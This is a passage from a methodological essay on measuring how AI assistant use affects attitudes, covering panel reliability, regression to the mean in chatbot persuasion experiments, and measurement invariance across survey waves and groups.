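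Kiley and Vaisey applied the method to 183 items from the General Social Survey panels of 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 items, and for most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first two waves, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer. If all these changes were temporary, about half, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again at wave 3. 147 people did, so about 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

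The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating in years when leading politicians were changing their position on gay marriage. Questions about church attendance, socialising in bars and gun ownership also showed updating. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that new friends, or owning the gun, help such changes last. On some subjects, updating was concentrated among people aged 30 or younger.

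In their 2021 study, Vaisey and Kiley analysed the same questions with models that had to fit all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed the three overlapping panels separately so they could check whether each result was repeated. In all three panels, the results favoured settled dispositions for 69 questions and updating for only three: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. Those three concern behaviour or possessions, not attitudes.

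Lersch (2023) disputed this conclusion with evidence from longer-running panels, in which attitudes changed after major life events. A panel that lasts four years could miss much of this change, because few people have a child or lose a partner in that time. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) add that none of these earlier methods, including Lersch's, can distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few.

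The two models imply very different long-term effects of AI use. Suppose each month of use moves someone's attitude by 0.01 SD. Under active updating, these shifts add up to 0.12 SD after a year. Under settled dispositions, each shift fades. If half of what remains disappears every month, the total never exceeds 0.02 SD, and almost nothing is left a few months after the person stops using the assistant. Preference drift could become large only if something like active updating occurs, or if the assistant's influence is strong enough to hold people far from their baseline for as long as they use it. A survey may be unable to distinguish these two possibilities while people are still using the assistant.

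The General Social Survey results give good reason to expect most effects of AI to be temporary, but they don't rule out lasting ones. The data end in 2014, and answers to the gay-rights questions suggest that people do update their views when public debate changes. The constant α in Kiley and Vaisey's equation also includes any shift that everyone shares, so if AI moved the whole population equally and permanently, φ would still be 0.5.

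### Lasting position, passing state and random error

A model that uses one answer per person per wave cannot distinguish a passing influence from random error, because both disappear by the next wave. This can mislead, as a study from outside attitude research shows. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A four-wave version of Heise's model fitted the data very well and gave a reliability of about 0.64. Taken literally, that estimate meant that mistakes in the index accounted for more than a third of the variance, which the researchers found hard to believe.

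They then added a count from a second index for one of the years. The best explanation was that both indexes were about 94% reliable and that the chemists' output varied from year to year around a fairly stable tendency to publish. The simpler model had counted this real variation as error. Another model fitted the data equally well, but it required two unconnected organisations to make nearly the same mistakes.

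Latent state-trait models make a similar separation for attitudes:

answer to question j at wave t = lasting position + passing state at wave t + lasting effect of question j + random error

The lasting effect of a question covers a person's consistent reactions to its particular wording. Someone who dislikes the word "welfare", for example, may react to it the same way at every wave.

To estimate all four parts, researchers need at least two questions about the same attitude in each of at least two waves. Suppose two basic-income questions each have a variance of 1.00, and the researchers find these covariances:

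| Pair of answers | Covariance | What the answers share |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, different waves | 0.50 | Lasting position |
| Different questions, same wave | 0.70 | Lasting position and passing state |
| Same question, different waves | 0.58 | Lasting position and lasting effect of the question |

The lasting position accounts for 0.50 of the variance, the passing state for 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and the lasting effect of the question for 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. The remaining 0.22 is random error. If only one of these questions were asked, in three waves, the correlation between any two waves would be 0.58, and Heise's formula would give a reliability of 0.58 and perfect stability, counting the passing state as error.

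This calculation assumes that both questions reflect the attitude equally strongly and that any passing state ends before the next wave. If researchers survey people on consecutive days, a mood that lasts a week will look like part of their lasting attitude. An influence that people renew by using an assistant every day will also look lasting, so some waves have to come after the exposure ends.

The simplest version of the model also assumes that people's lasting positions stay fixed during the study, which would rule out the effect researchers are looking for. In a trial, they should let the average lasting position change and test whether it changes more in one group than the other. A sensible minimum would be two waves before the exposure and two well after it, with at least two questions each time. Cernat and colleagues note that latent state-trait models, like Heise's, sometimes fail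 to produce a solution, so large samples and extra questions help.

### Measuring change in one person

Subtracting each person's first answer from their last is an unreliable way to identify which users changed. Suppose a scale has a variance of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.80 at both waves, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.70. The change scores then have a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.60. Random error accounts for 0.40 of this, 0.20 from each wave. The remaining 0.20 reflects real differences in how much people changed, so the reliability of the change scores is 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. The formula for the effect of error in reported AI use, (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), also gives 0.33. As with reported use, subtraction is least reliable when people's positions are stable.

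A list of the users who changed most would therefore consist largely of people with unusually large errors. Random error also weakens correlations with change. If people's real change in attitude correlates at 0.30 with the number of minutes they spend with an assistant, the observed correlation will be about 0.17 (0.30 × √0.33), even if the researchers measure the minutes perfectly.

The reliable change index, which comes from psychotherapy research, tests whether one person's change is larger than random error would usually produce:

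index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change. With a reliability of 0.80, the square root is √0.40 = 0.63, so a person's score has to change by more than 1.96 × 0.63 = 1.24 SD. The table shows the threshold for several levels of reliability, along with its equivalent in points on a five-point scale with an SD of 1.4 points, as in the basic-income trial by Velez and colleagues.

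| Reliability | Change needed, in SD | Change needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.7 |
| 0.66 | 1.62 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.2 |

The user who moved from 3 to 4 on basic income would not reach the threshold even on the most reliable of these scales. The openly persuasive conversation in that trial moved people by an average of 0.36 SD, also well below the threshold. A person who does not reach the threshold may still have changed, because the index only identifies changes that random error is unlikely to explain.

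Crossing the threshold does not prove that a particular person changed. If 1,000 people's true scores stay the same, about 50 will cross it by chance. Researchers who report how many AI users crossed it should report the same figure for the comparison group. If 70 of 1,000 AI users and 50 of 1,000 other people cross the threshold, AI use may explain about 20 of the 70, but nobody can tell which 20. If researchers calculate the threshold from a single-sitting reliability estimate, such as Cronbach's alpha, temporary states such as mood can also push people over it.

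### Why group averages can still reveal small effects

Random errors in different people's answers are independent, so they mostly cancel in an average. Suppose a trial has 1,500 people in each group and uses the scale with a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70 between waves. If researchers adjust for people's first scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 0.05 SD either side of the estimate. They would usually detect a true effect of 0.10 SD, although that is a twelfth of the change that would count as reliable in one person. Without random error, the interval would extend about 0.03 SD either side.

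An average effect can be precise even when the change scores have no reliability. If the assistant moves every user by exactly 0.10 SD and nothing else changes, everyone's true change is the same, so all the variance in the change scores is random error. The scores are useless for ranking users, but their average is still a good estimate of the effect.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If an assistant moved half its users up by 0.30 SD and the other half down by 0.30 SD, the average effect would be zero, but the variance of the change scores would rise by 0.30² = 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.69. A study with 1,500 people per group could probably detect this increase. Researchers should compare the variance of the change scores between groups as well as the average. A higher variance in the AI group would suggest that the assistant affected people differently, unless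 it had only made their answers more erratic.

### Error in the answers and error in AI use

On a scale with many points, random error in people's answers does not bias the average difference between groups, although it shrinks the difference when researchers express it in standard deviations. The main drawback is a wider confidence interval. Alwin therefore describes tests of average differences as conservative when answers contain random error.

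On questions with only two options, however, random errors push both groups' results towards 50%, because someone whose real answer is yes can only err towards no, and vice versa. King and Jenke reported that about 25% of people switch answers on such questions. If random error explains all the switching, each answer has about a 15% chance of being wrong, and a real difference of 5 percentage points between the groups would appear as about 3.5. This is another reason to prefer scales made up of several questions.

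Error in reported AI use, by contrast, biases the estimated effect. With a reliability of 0.80, people who report using AI two days a week more than average will actually use it only about 1.6 days more, because some of them overreported. Researchers who divide the difference in attitudes by two days instead of 1.6 will underestimate the effect of each day, and a larger sample will narrow the interval around their estimate without correcting the bias. *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* notes that researchers often blame such errors when comparing the same people over time gives estimates that seem too low.

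A trial's intention-to-treat estimate avoids this bias because researchers know exactly which assignment each person received. The bias returns if they relate attitudes to how many minutes people say they used the assistant.

Random error in people's first answers can also bias studies without random assignment. Suppose heavy AI users start out 0.50 SD more favourable to a policy than other people, and nobody's view changes. If the first answer has a reliability of 0.80, adjusting for it removes only 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 SD of the gap. The remaining 0.10 SD would look like an effect of AI. Random assignment largely prevents this, because the groups start with nearly the same average true score. In an observational study, researchers can correct for the error if they have a good estimate of reliability, or they can use several questions to measure initial attitudes as a latent variable.

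## Regression to the mean when a chatbot argues against the first answer

Random error in first answers can create a false effect even in an experiment. In many persuasion studies, the chatbot argues against whatever the participant said first, so supporters of a policy hear the case against it and opponents hear the case for it. As with the Reddit comments, extreme first answers tend to be followed by more moderate ones, even if the chatbot persuades nobody. This regression to the mean always moves answers in the direction the chatbot argues.

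### How large the false effect is

Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody, and answers have the same average and spread both times. The slope of a regression line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 1 here. If r is the retest correlation, the best straight-line prediction of a person's second answer is therefore:

expected second answer = overall mean + r × (first answer − overall mean)

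Subtracting this from the first answer, and averaging over a group that researchers selected by its first answers, gives:

false change towards the mean = (1 − r) × (group's first average − overall mean)

For example, suppose a five-point question about basic income has an overall mean of 3, an SD of 1.4 and a retest correlation of 0.75. Supporters who average 4.2 at first would fall by 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 points from regression to the mean alone, and opponents who average 1.8 would rise by 0.30. Because the chatbot argued against each group's first answer, both changes would count as successes. The apparent effect would be 0.21 SD, about six times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

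The false effect also grows if the retest correlation falls over time. If the correlation were 0.90 right after the conversation and 0.75 two weeks later, the false effect would rise from 0.12 to 0.30 points, and the persuasion would seem to have strengthened.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, produced apparent conformity without any social influence. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, and told them that other students' average rating was on the screen but hidden. The computer set most of these hidden averages above or below the student's own rating. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, they appeared, in a standard analysis, to conform to the averages they had never seen. The effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the first rating.

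### The Hong Kong study of moral judgements

Teng and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Hong Kong with 53 people, whose average age was 23. In each of eight rounds, participants read a scenario, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved on nine-point scales, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to shift the immorality rating. In the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios once more.

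If the first immorality rating was above 5, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, for instance by citing the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, citing considerations such as foreseeable harm. At exactly 5, it chose a side at random. It was instructed to sound neutral and never reveal its aim.

All 47 people who returned had ratings that the chatbot argued down, but only 26 also had ratings below 5 that it argued up. The researchers therefore analysed the 26 separately. The table shows their average immorality ratings and the retest correlations at which regression alone would produce the changes:

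| Ratings | First | After the chat | At 14–16 days | Correlation needed after the chat | Correlation needed at 14–16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued down, 26 people | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Argued up, 26 people | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Control, 26 people | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | – | – |
| Argued down, 47 people | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Control, 47 people | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | – | – |

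The apparent stability of the control ratings doesn't rule out strong regression to the mean, because the researchers averaged ratings from both sides of the midpoint. High ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out in such an average.

The correlations in the table are illustrative. They assume that the control group's first average is the right centre for all the ratings, that the relationship between first and later ratings is a straight line, and that the spread of ratings stays the same. Retest correlations from other studies suggest how plausible the table's values are. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between its control group's two answers to a question about feminism in the same session. If moral ratings are nearly as stable over five minutes, regression explains little of the immediate change in either direction.

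After two weeks, regression to the mean could explain much more of the change. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of moral dilemmas, the average retest correlation was 0.66 between the first two waves and 0.74 between the next two, with about a week between waves. With correlations in this range, regression would produce a fall of 0.49 to 0.65 points among the 47 people, whose ratings fell by 0.67. It would produce a rise of 0.58 to 0.75 points among the ratings that the chatbot argued up, which rose by 1.48. Regression could therefore account for most or almost all of the lasting fall, but about half or more of the lasting rise would need another explanation.

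These conclusions depend somewhat on which average is used as the centre. Teng and colleagues also give an average first rating of 6.06 for the people who returned. With that centre, regression alone would need a correlation of 0.53 to produce the two-week fall among all 47 people, and 0.48 to produce the rise. Regression would then explain less of the fall and more of the rise.

Ratings of the scenarios were probably prone to random error. The researchers chose these scenarios because people in a pilot study had rated them close to the middle of the scale, which left room for change in both directions. But those people were not very sure of their ratings, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale.

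Teng and colleagues stress that the effects grew over the two weeks. But a falling retest correlation would produce the same pattern, and the immediate and two-week ratings did not differ statistically significantly. Punishment ratings did not fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency. When it argued for strictness, they rose significantly only at the follow-up. A delayed effect would be strange after a five-minute conversation, and regression or chance could also explain the later rise.

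### A persuasion index with the same problem

The researchers also combined both directions into a single index by dividing the change in each rating by the first rating. For the persuaded ratings, they counted change in the chatbot's direction as positive. For the control ratings, they used the raw change, without reversing the sign for ratings above 5. At follow-up, the index averaged 0.158 for the persuaded ratings and 0.030 for the control ratings (p = 0.043).

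Regression therefore raises the persuaded index whether the chatbot argued a rating up or down, but partly cancels in the control index. With a retest correlation of 0.66, it would add about 0.09 for ratings the chatbot argued down and 0.24 for those it argued up. A mix of the two could produce the reported 0.158 even if no persuasion lasted.

Dividing by the first rating adds another distortion, because a rise from 3 to 4 counts as +0.33 while a fall from 7 to 6 counts as only −0.14. This may be why the control index was slightly positive at follow-up even though the average control rating had fallen. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) calls this kind of problem mathematical coupling. The outcome is calculated partly from the starting value, which can create a spurious correlation between them.

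### Does the supplement rule out regression?

Teng and colleagues say that analyses in their supplement rule out regression to the mean. In these, they split the control ratings at 5 as well, to compare high ratings with high and low with low. This is the right approach, but they did not apply it to the change that matters for a lasting effect.

The first analysis looked at the change from the first rating to the one straight after the conversation. The persuaded ratings changed and the control ratings did not, and the difference was significant in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just significant.

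The researchers then compared ratings from just after the conversation with ratings at the follow-up. High ratings in the control group fell significantly (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed about the same, and the difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.033). The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted.

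The result suggests that the effect faded. Straight after the conversation, the persuaded ratings had fallen but the high control ratings had not. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell too, so the gap the chatbot had created shrank. If the high control ratings fell by 0.50 points over the whole period, for example, only 0.17 of the 0.67-point fall in the persuaded ratings would be due to the chatbot. The researchers report that the fall in the control ratings was significant, but they don't give its size.

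For strictness, low control ratings tended to rise after the conversation, while the persuaded ratings did not rise further. The difference was not significant (p = 0.120), and the test seems to have included only about 19 people.

To test for a lasting effect, the researchers should have taken persuaded and control ratings on the same side of 5 and compared how much each group changed between the first rating and the follow-up. They have the data for this comparison, but the supplement does not include it. Without it, the study supports an immediate effect and leaves a lasting move towards strictness plausible, but it does not show that the move towards leniency lasted.

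Regression to the mean also affects Teng and colleagues' suggestion that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence. They cite a 2014 study in which conformity to other people's ratings lasted no more than three days. According to Yu and Chen, conformity in that study also seemed to persist at three months until the researchers controlled for regression. Teng and colleagues are therefore comparing a result that may still contain regression with one that was corrected for it.

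### How to remove the false effect

The best remedy is to include a randomised control group and score both groups by the same rule. For each person, researchers work out which side the chatbot argued, or would have argued, and count a change towards that side as positive. Velez and colleagues did this in their basic-income trial.

In the earlier example, suppose each group has equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and the chatbot really moves everyone by 0.10 points:

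| Group | Supporters | Opponents | Average change, signed by the rule | Average change, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 4.2 → 3.8 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Control | 4.2 → 3.9 | 1.8 → 2.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Difference | | | 0.10 | 0 |

Signing both groups gives the true effect of 0.10. Signing only the persuaded group and comparing it with the unsigned control average would give 0.40. Signing both groups works without the regression formula or the retest correlation because random assignment gives the groups similar first answers and errors, so both regress by the same amount on average. In a design like the Hong Kong one, researchers would randomly assign each person's scenarios to the two chatbots and sign the control ratings in the same way as the persuaded ones.

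A control group can also show that a real effect remains after correcting for regression. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015), 54 women rated 180 faces twice. Half the women, chosen at random, saw ratings that supposedly came from other people. For the other half, the computer generated ratings by the same rule but didn't show them. Both groups appeared to conform, but the group that saw the ratings appeared to conform more. Correcting for regression reduced that group's average conformity score from 0.235 to 0.100, which was still clearly above zero.

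The comparison group can also use a chatbot. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, randomly assigned 83 people to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or gave both sides. Participants then discussed the topic with another person. Of those whose chatbot opposed them, 59% changed their opinion, but so did 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with them and 31% of those whose chatbot gave both sides. The opposing chatbot's effect is therefore closer to 26 or 28 percentage points than to 59, and this estimate is imprecise because the study was small.

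Another remedy is to randomise which side the chatbot argues, regardless of the person's first answer. Frantzi and colleagues did this with 616 people in the UK, who either had a spoken conversation about feminism with a chatbot or recorded their own views. The researchers instructed some chatbots to maintain that feminism had gone too far and others that it had not gone far enough, and gave the rest no stance. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in both directions, but further when that side was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the chatbot had no assigned stance. An index that counts every move towards the chatbot's side as positive would hide this asymmetry. The drawback of randomising is that some people hear arguments for a view they already hold, so their opinions have little room to move. Researchers can still estimate the effect on people who initially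 disagreed with the chatbot's side by comparing people with similar first answers across the groups.

Randomizing which side the chatbot takes is useful even without a control group. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, randomly assigned a chatbot's opinions on five yes-or-no policy questions. People changed 19% of their answers after talking to it, which could be ordinary wavering, since the study had no group without an interaction. But they changed their answers more often when the chatbot had disagreed with them than when it had agreed, and wavering would not produce that difference.

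Researchers who can't randomise which side the chatbot argues or include a control group can reduce regression to the mean by taking several baseline measurements, ideally on different days. Suppose people's true scores do not change and a single answer has a reliability of 0.70. If researchers select people by one answer, their scores will appear to move 30% of the way to the mean, on average. If researchers select them by the average of three answers and measure change from that average, the false change falls to 12.5%, because the average has a reliability of 0.875.

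They can also set the chatbot's direction from one baseline and measure change from another, as Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) suggests. In the basic-income example, supporters who average 4.2 on the baseline that sets the direction would average 3.9 on the other one. If nothing else changes, they would average 3.9 at follow-up too. But if real views drift over time, the first baseline will correlate less with the follow-up than with the second baseline, and some of the false effect will remain:

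remaining false change = (correlation between baselines − correlation of first baseline with follow-up) × first baseline's distance from the mean

With correlations of 0.75 and 0.65, the remaining false change is 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 points. It will usually be larger in longer studies, so separate baselines protect a claim of lasting change less well than a control group does.

Corrections after a study rely on more assumptions. Yu and Chen recommend adjusting for the first rating or removing extreme ratings until the conditions match. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that this can distort the estimate if people with extreme first ratings are also easier or harder to influence. They instead estimated regression from their control group and subtracted it from the other group's changes. In the control group, ratings fell by 0.37 points for each point they had started above the person's average.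 If a study has no control group, researchers should at least report how large the false effect would be at several plausible retest correlations.

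## Checking that the questions still mean the same thing

A randomised control group accounts for regression to the mean, but it helps less if months of using an assistant change how one group understands the questions.

Suppose a survey asks people in January and June how much they trust AI, from 1 to 5. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three kinds of change that could lie behind a different answer. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, explain all three, and each could occur with AI use:

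- Alpha change is a real change in the attitude. A user trusts AI more in June, and understands the question and the answer scale as they did in January.
- Beta change is a recalibration of the answer scale. A user trusts AI as much as before but has met people who let an assistant run their whole diary. The level of trust that used to seem like a 4 now seems like a 3.
- Gamma change is a redefinition of the concept. In January, "trusting AI" meant believing its factual answers. By June the user has discussed a divorce with it, and "trusting AI" means confiding in it.

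Only alpha change shows that the attitude moved. Gamma change may be a more interesting effect of AI use than a rise in trust, but it means the earlier and later answers are about different things, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

Response shift covers both beta and gamma change. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The researchers suspected that the programme had changed participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic. Health researchers later added reprioritisation, where the parts of a concept change in importance to someone. For example, a user might come to care more about privacy than accuracy when deciding how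 much they trust AI.

### How one question can imitate an effect

The usual model of a survey answer is:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

*y*ᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼηᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here *i* is the person, *j* the question and η the attitude. The loading is how much the answer changes, on average, when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero. With an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 0.8, people with an attitude of 3 would answer 2.9 on average. Because attitudes have no natural unit, researchers usually fix one question's loading at 1 and measure the attitude in that question's units.

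Response shift changes a question's intercept or loading. In *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) treat a changed intercept as recalibration and a changed loading as reprioritisation. If a loading falls to zero, they conclude that people no longer see the question as part of the concept.

Suppose a scale averages three questions about basic income and has an SD of 0.8 points. Over several months, people come to read one question more loosely, and its intercept rises by 0.3 points. The scale average then rises by 0.3 / 3 = 0.1 points, or 0.125 SD, even though nobody's attitude has changed. This rise is over three times the 0.034 SD effect of hidden persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

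The separate questions can reveal this problem, but only if they don't all drift together. If the three loadings are equal, the average answers would change as follows:

| What happened | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attitude moved | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Question 3 drifted | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| All three questions drifted equally | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

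The first and last rows are identical, so no analysis of these averages can distinguish a real change from a drift that affects every question equally.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test for drift by holding more and more of the measurement equation equal across waves or groups:

| Level | What the model holds equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which attitude | The general structure of the answers |
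| Metric | Loadings as well | How strongly the attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average attitudes |
| Strict | Error variances as well | The spread and reliability of raw scale scores |

A study of whether AI changed people's attitudes needs at least scalar invariance. Strict invariance matters when researchers report effects in standard deviations, because a change in random error changes the standard deviation.

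If a constraint is wrong, the model fits the data noticeably worse. A chi-square test shows whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce, but in samples of thousands it also detects trivial differences. Most researchers therefore rely on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than one in which all the answers are unrelated, where 1 is perfect. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit after allowing for the model's complexity, where 0 is perfect. *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, a three-wave study, uses the common criteria that CFI should be above 0.90 and RMSEA below 0.08, and that at each new level CFI should fall by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rise by no more than 0.015.

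These limits are conventions, and different criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same data. *Problematic smartphone use is more strongly associated with academic procrastination* compared students at two educational stages. Holding the intercepts equal lowered CFI by only 0.007, but the chi-square test clearly rejected equal intercepts. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* allows CFI to fall by only 0.002 at the scalar level for ordinal questions, whose answers are ordered categories.

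Fit indices also don't show how much a violation changes the result. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding questions that work differently across groups, warns that a statistically detectable difference may have little practical effect. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the scale average, and several small ones in the same direction can add up. Researchers should therefore report the estimated effect of AI with and without assuming equal intercepts.

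Most attitude questions are ordinal, so the equation above is only an approximation. For a question with five answers, a threshold model assumes that each person has a position on a continuous scale, which four thresholds divide into the five answers. Someone answers 4 if their position is between the third and fourth thresholds. If they now need a stronger opinion before choosing "strongly agree", the fourth threshold has moved up. *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies* applies this kind of model to depression and anxiety questionnaires. The choice of model can change the conclusion, as it did in the smartphone study, where equal loadings seemed acceptable when the researchers treated the answers as continuous but not when they used methods for ordinal data.

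Invariance tests seem to be rare in studies of AI use, although nobody appears to have counted them. One exception is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults talked to an AI about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation in four weekly sessions. *Talk2AI* tested two scales, one for trust in language models and one for how much people enjoy demanding thinking, and concludes that both kept their meaning across the four waves.

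The evidence that the questions kept the same meaning is weak. The trust scale's CFI fell by 0.010 at the scalar level, which is just acceptable, but even the configural model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.891 and an RMSEA of 0.110. The thinking scale's CFI fell by 0.011 and passed only because the researchers set their limit at 0.011. They also report no invariance tests across the groups they had randomly assigned to different AI models.

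### Testing across groups as well as waves

A control group corrects for drift that affects both groups equally. If a widely reported pilot scheme leads both groups to interpret a basic-income question more loosely, both averages rise by 0.125 SD and the difference between them stays at zero. But if only the AI group's interpretation changes, perhaps because the assistant always describes basic income in a particular way, the 0.125 SD rise will look like a change in attitude.

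Researchers therefore need to compare four sets of answers, from both groups before and after the exposure. For a trial's estimated effect, it matters most that the two groups read the questions the same way at the final wave. The estimate can be right even if both groups now read the questions differently from before. To say how far either group moved, researchers also need that group to have read the questions the same way in both waves.

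Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, show a simple way to check for drift between groups. If a treatment changes only the underlying attitude, it should move each measure in proportion to that measure's loading. They reanalysed data on 1,578 people from an experiment in which participants had one of two kinds of conversation about immigrants with a canvasser, or neither. One index measured attitudes to undocumented immigrants and another views on immigration policy. The policy index's loading was 1.55 times the attitude index's, so effects on it should have been larger by about the same factor. The fuller conversation moved the attitude index by 0.42 points and the policy index by 0.69, which is 1.65 times as much. A test covering both kinds of conversation found no sign that the effects were out of proportion (p = 0.98).

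Fu and Green also tested whether the loadings and error variances were equal across the three groups. They found no clear evidence of a difference (p = 0.171), but they regard the result as some reason for concern.

Small trials can easily miss a drift that matters. In the basic-income example, a drift of 0.08 points in one question would produce a false effect of 0.034 SD. Comparing that question with the average of the other two would detect the drift about 70% of the time with 1,500 people per group, and about 30% with 500. These detection rates assume that each question has an SD of 1 and that the questions correlate at 0.46, which gives the scale its SD of 0.8.

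Response shift, a change in how people interpret the questions, may hardly matter in a medical trial but could outweigh the effect being measured in a trial of AI and attitudes. Verdam and colleagues re-analysed four trials of psychological treatments. In two combined insomnia trials, the treated group's answers to a question about staying asleep fell further than their other answers predicted, but the control group's did not. Allowing for this reduced the treated group's estimated improvement from 1.92 to 1.75 SD. Verdam and colleagues conclude that response shift had little influence on the trials' results, which is reasonable for such large effects. But the 0.17 SD difference is five times the effect of hidden persuasion.

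A questionnaire can fail an invariance test even when people read its questions the same way, because a treatment can affect some items more than others. The insomnia treatment limited people's time in bed so that they would sleep for more of it, which may have helped them stay asleep more than it relieved their other symptoms. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) found that the effects of antidepressants vary considerably between symptoms. Similarly, an assistant might change only what users believe about the cost of a basic income. Statistics alone can't distinguish this from a change in meaning, so researchers should interview some people from each group about what they had in mind when they answered.

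### Freeing the questions that drift

If only some questions drift, researchers can use a partial invariance model. They let the intercepts of those questions differ between waves and use the stable questions, called anchors, to compare average attitudes. If question 3 drifted in the basic-income example, they would give it a separate intercept at each wave and find no change in attitude, because the answers to questions 1 and 2 had not moved.

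*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) simulated eight-question scales in which four questions worked differently in two groups. A simple average gave biased estimates of the difference between the groups, and so did a model that forced all the intercepts to be equal. A third model used the four stable questions as anchors, which separates the real difference between the groups from differences in how the questions work.

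Researchers know which questions are stable in a simulation, but in a real study they have to infer this from the answers, and they can get it wrong. If questions 2 and 3 both drift up by 0.3 points while question 1 stays the same, a model that uses 2 and 3 as anchors will show the attitude rising and question 1 drifting down. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites advice that two stable questions can be enough, and a simulation in which estimates remained unbiased with up to 80% of questions unstable. These findings are reassuring only if the questions used as anchors are the stable ones.

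Researchers should choose likely anchors before the trial, preferring plainly worded questions whose meaning the assistant is unlikely to change. They should then repeat the analysis with other anchors and report how much the estimate changes. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) lists approximate invariance as another option alongside partial invariance. Approximate invariance allows small differences in many intercepts instead of large ones in a few, so it works better when many questions have drifted slightly than when one has drifted a lot.

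### Anchoring vignettes and the then-test

When every question may have changed in meaning, researchers need information from outside the scale. They can get it from anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional characters that people rate as well as themselves. Respondents might read about Anna, who lets an assistant plan her holidays but checks every price, and rate how much she trusts AI. The description is the same in January and June, so if Anna's average rating falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and people's average rating of themselves falls from 4.0 to 3.6, they have probably become stricter about what counts as trust.

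This reasoning assumes that people judge Anna by the same standard as themselves, and that they understand her behaviour the same way each time. The second assumption is doubtful in a study of AI. After months with an assistant, a user may see Anna's price checks as a sign of distrust rather than ordinary care. Vignettes can therefore help correct for beta change, but gamma change may affect them as much as it affects the original question. They also lengthen the survey, since people have to rate several characters at every wave.

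The then-test asks people at the end of a study to rate themselves as they were at the start. Both ratings should then use the same standard:

apparent recalibration = remembered starting level − original first answer

corrected change = final answer − remembered starting level

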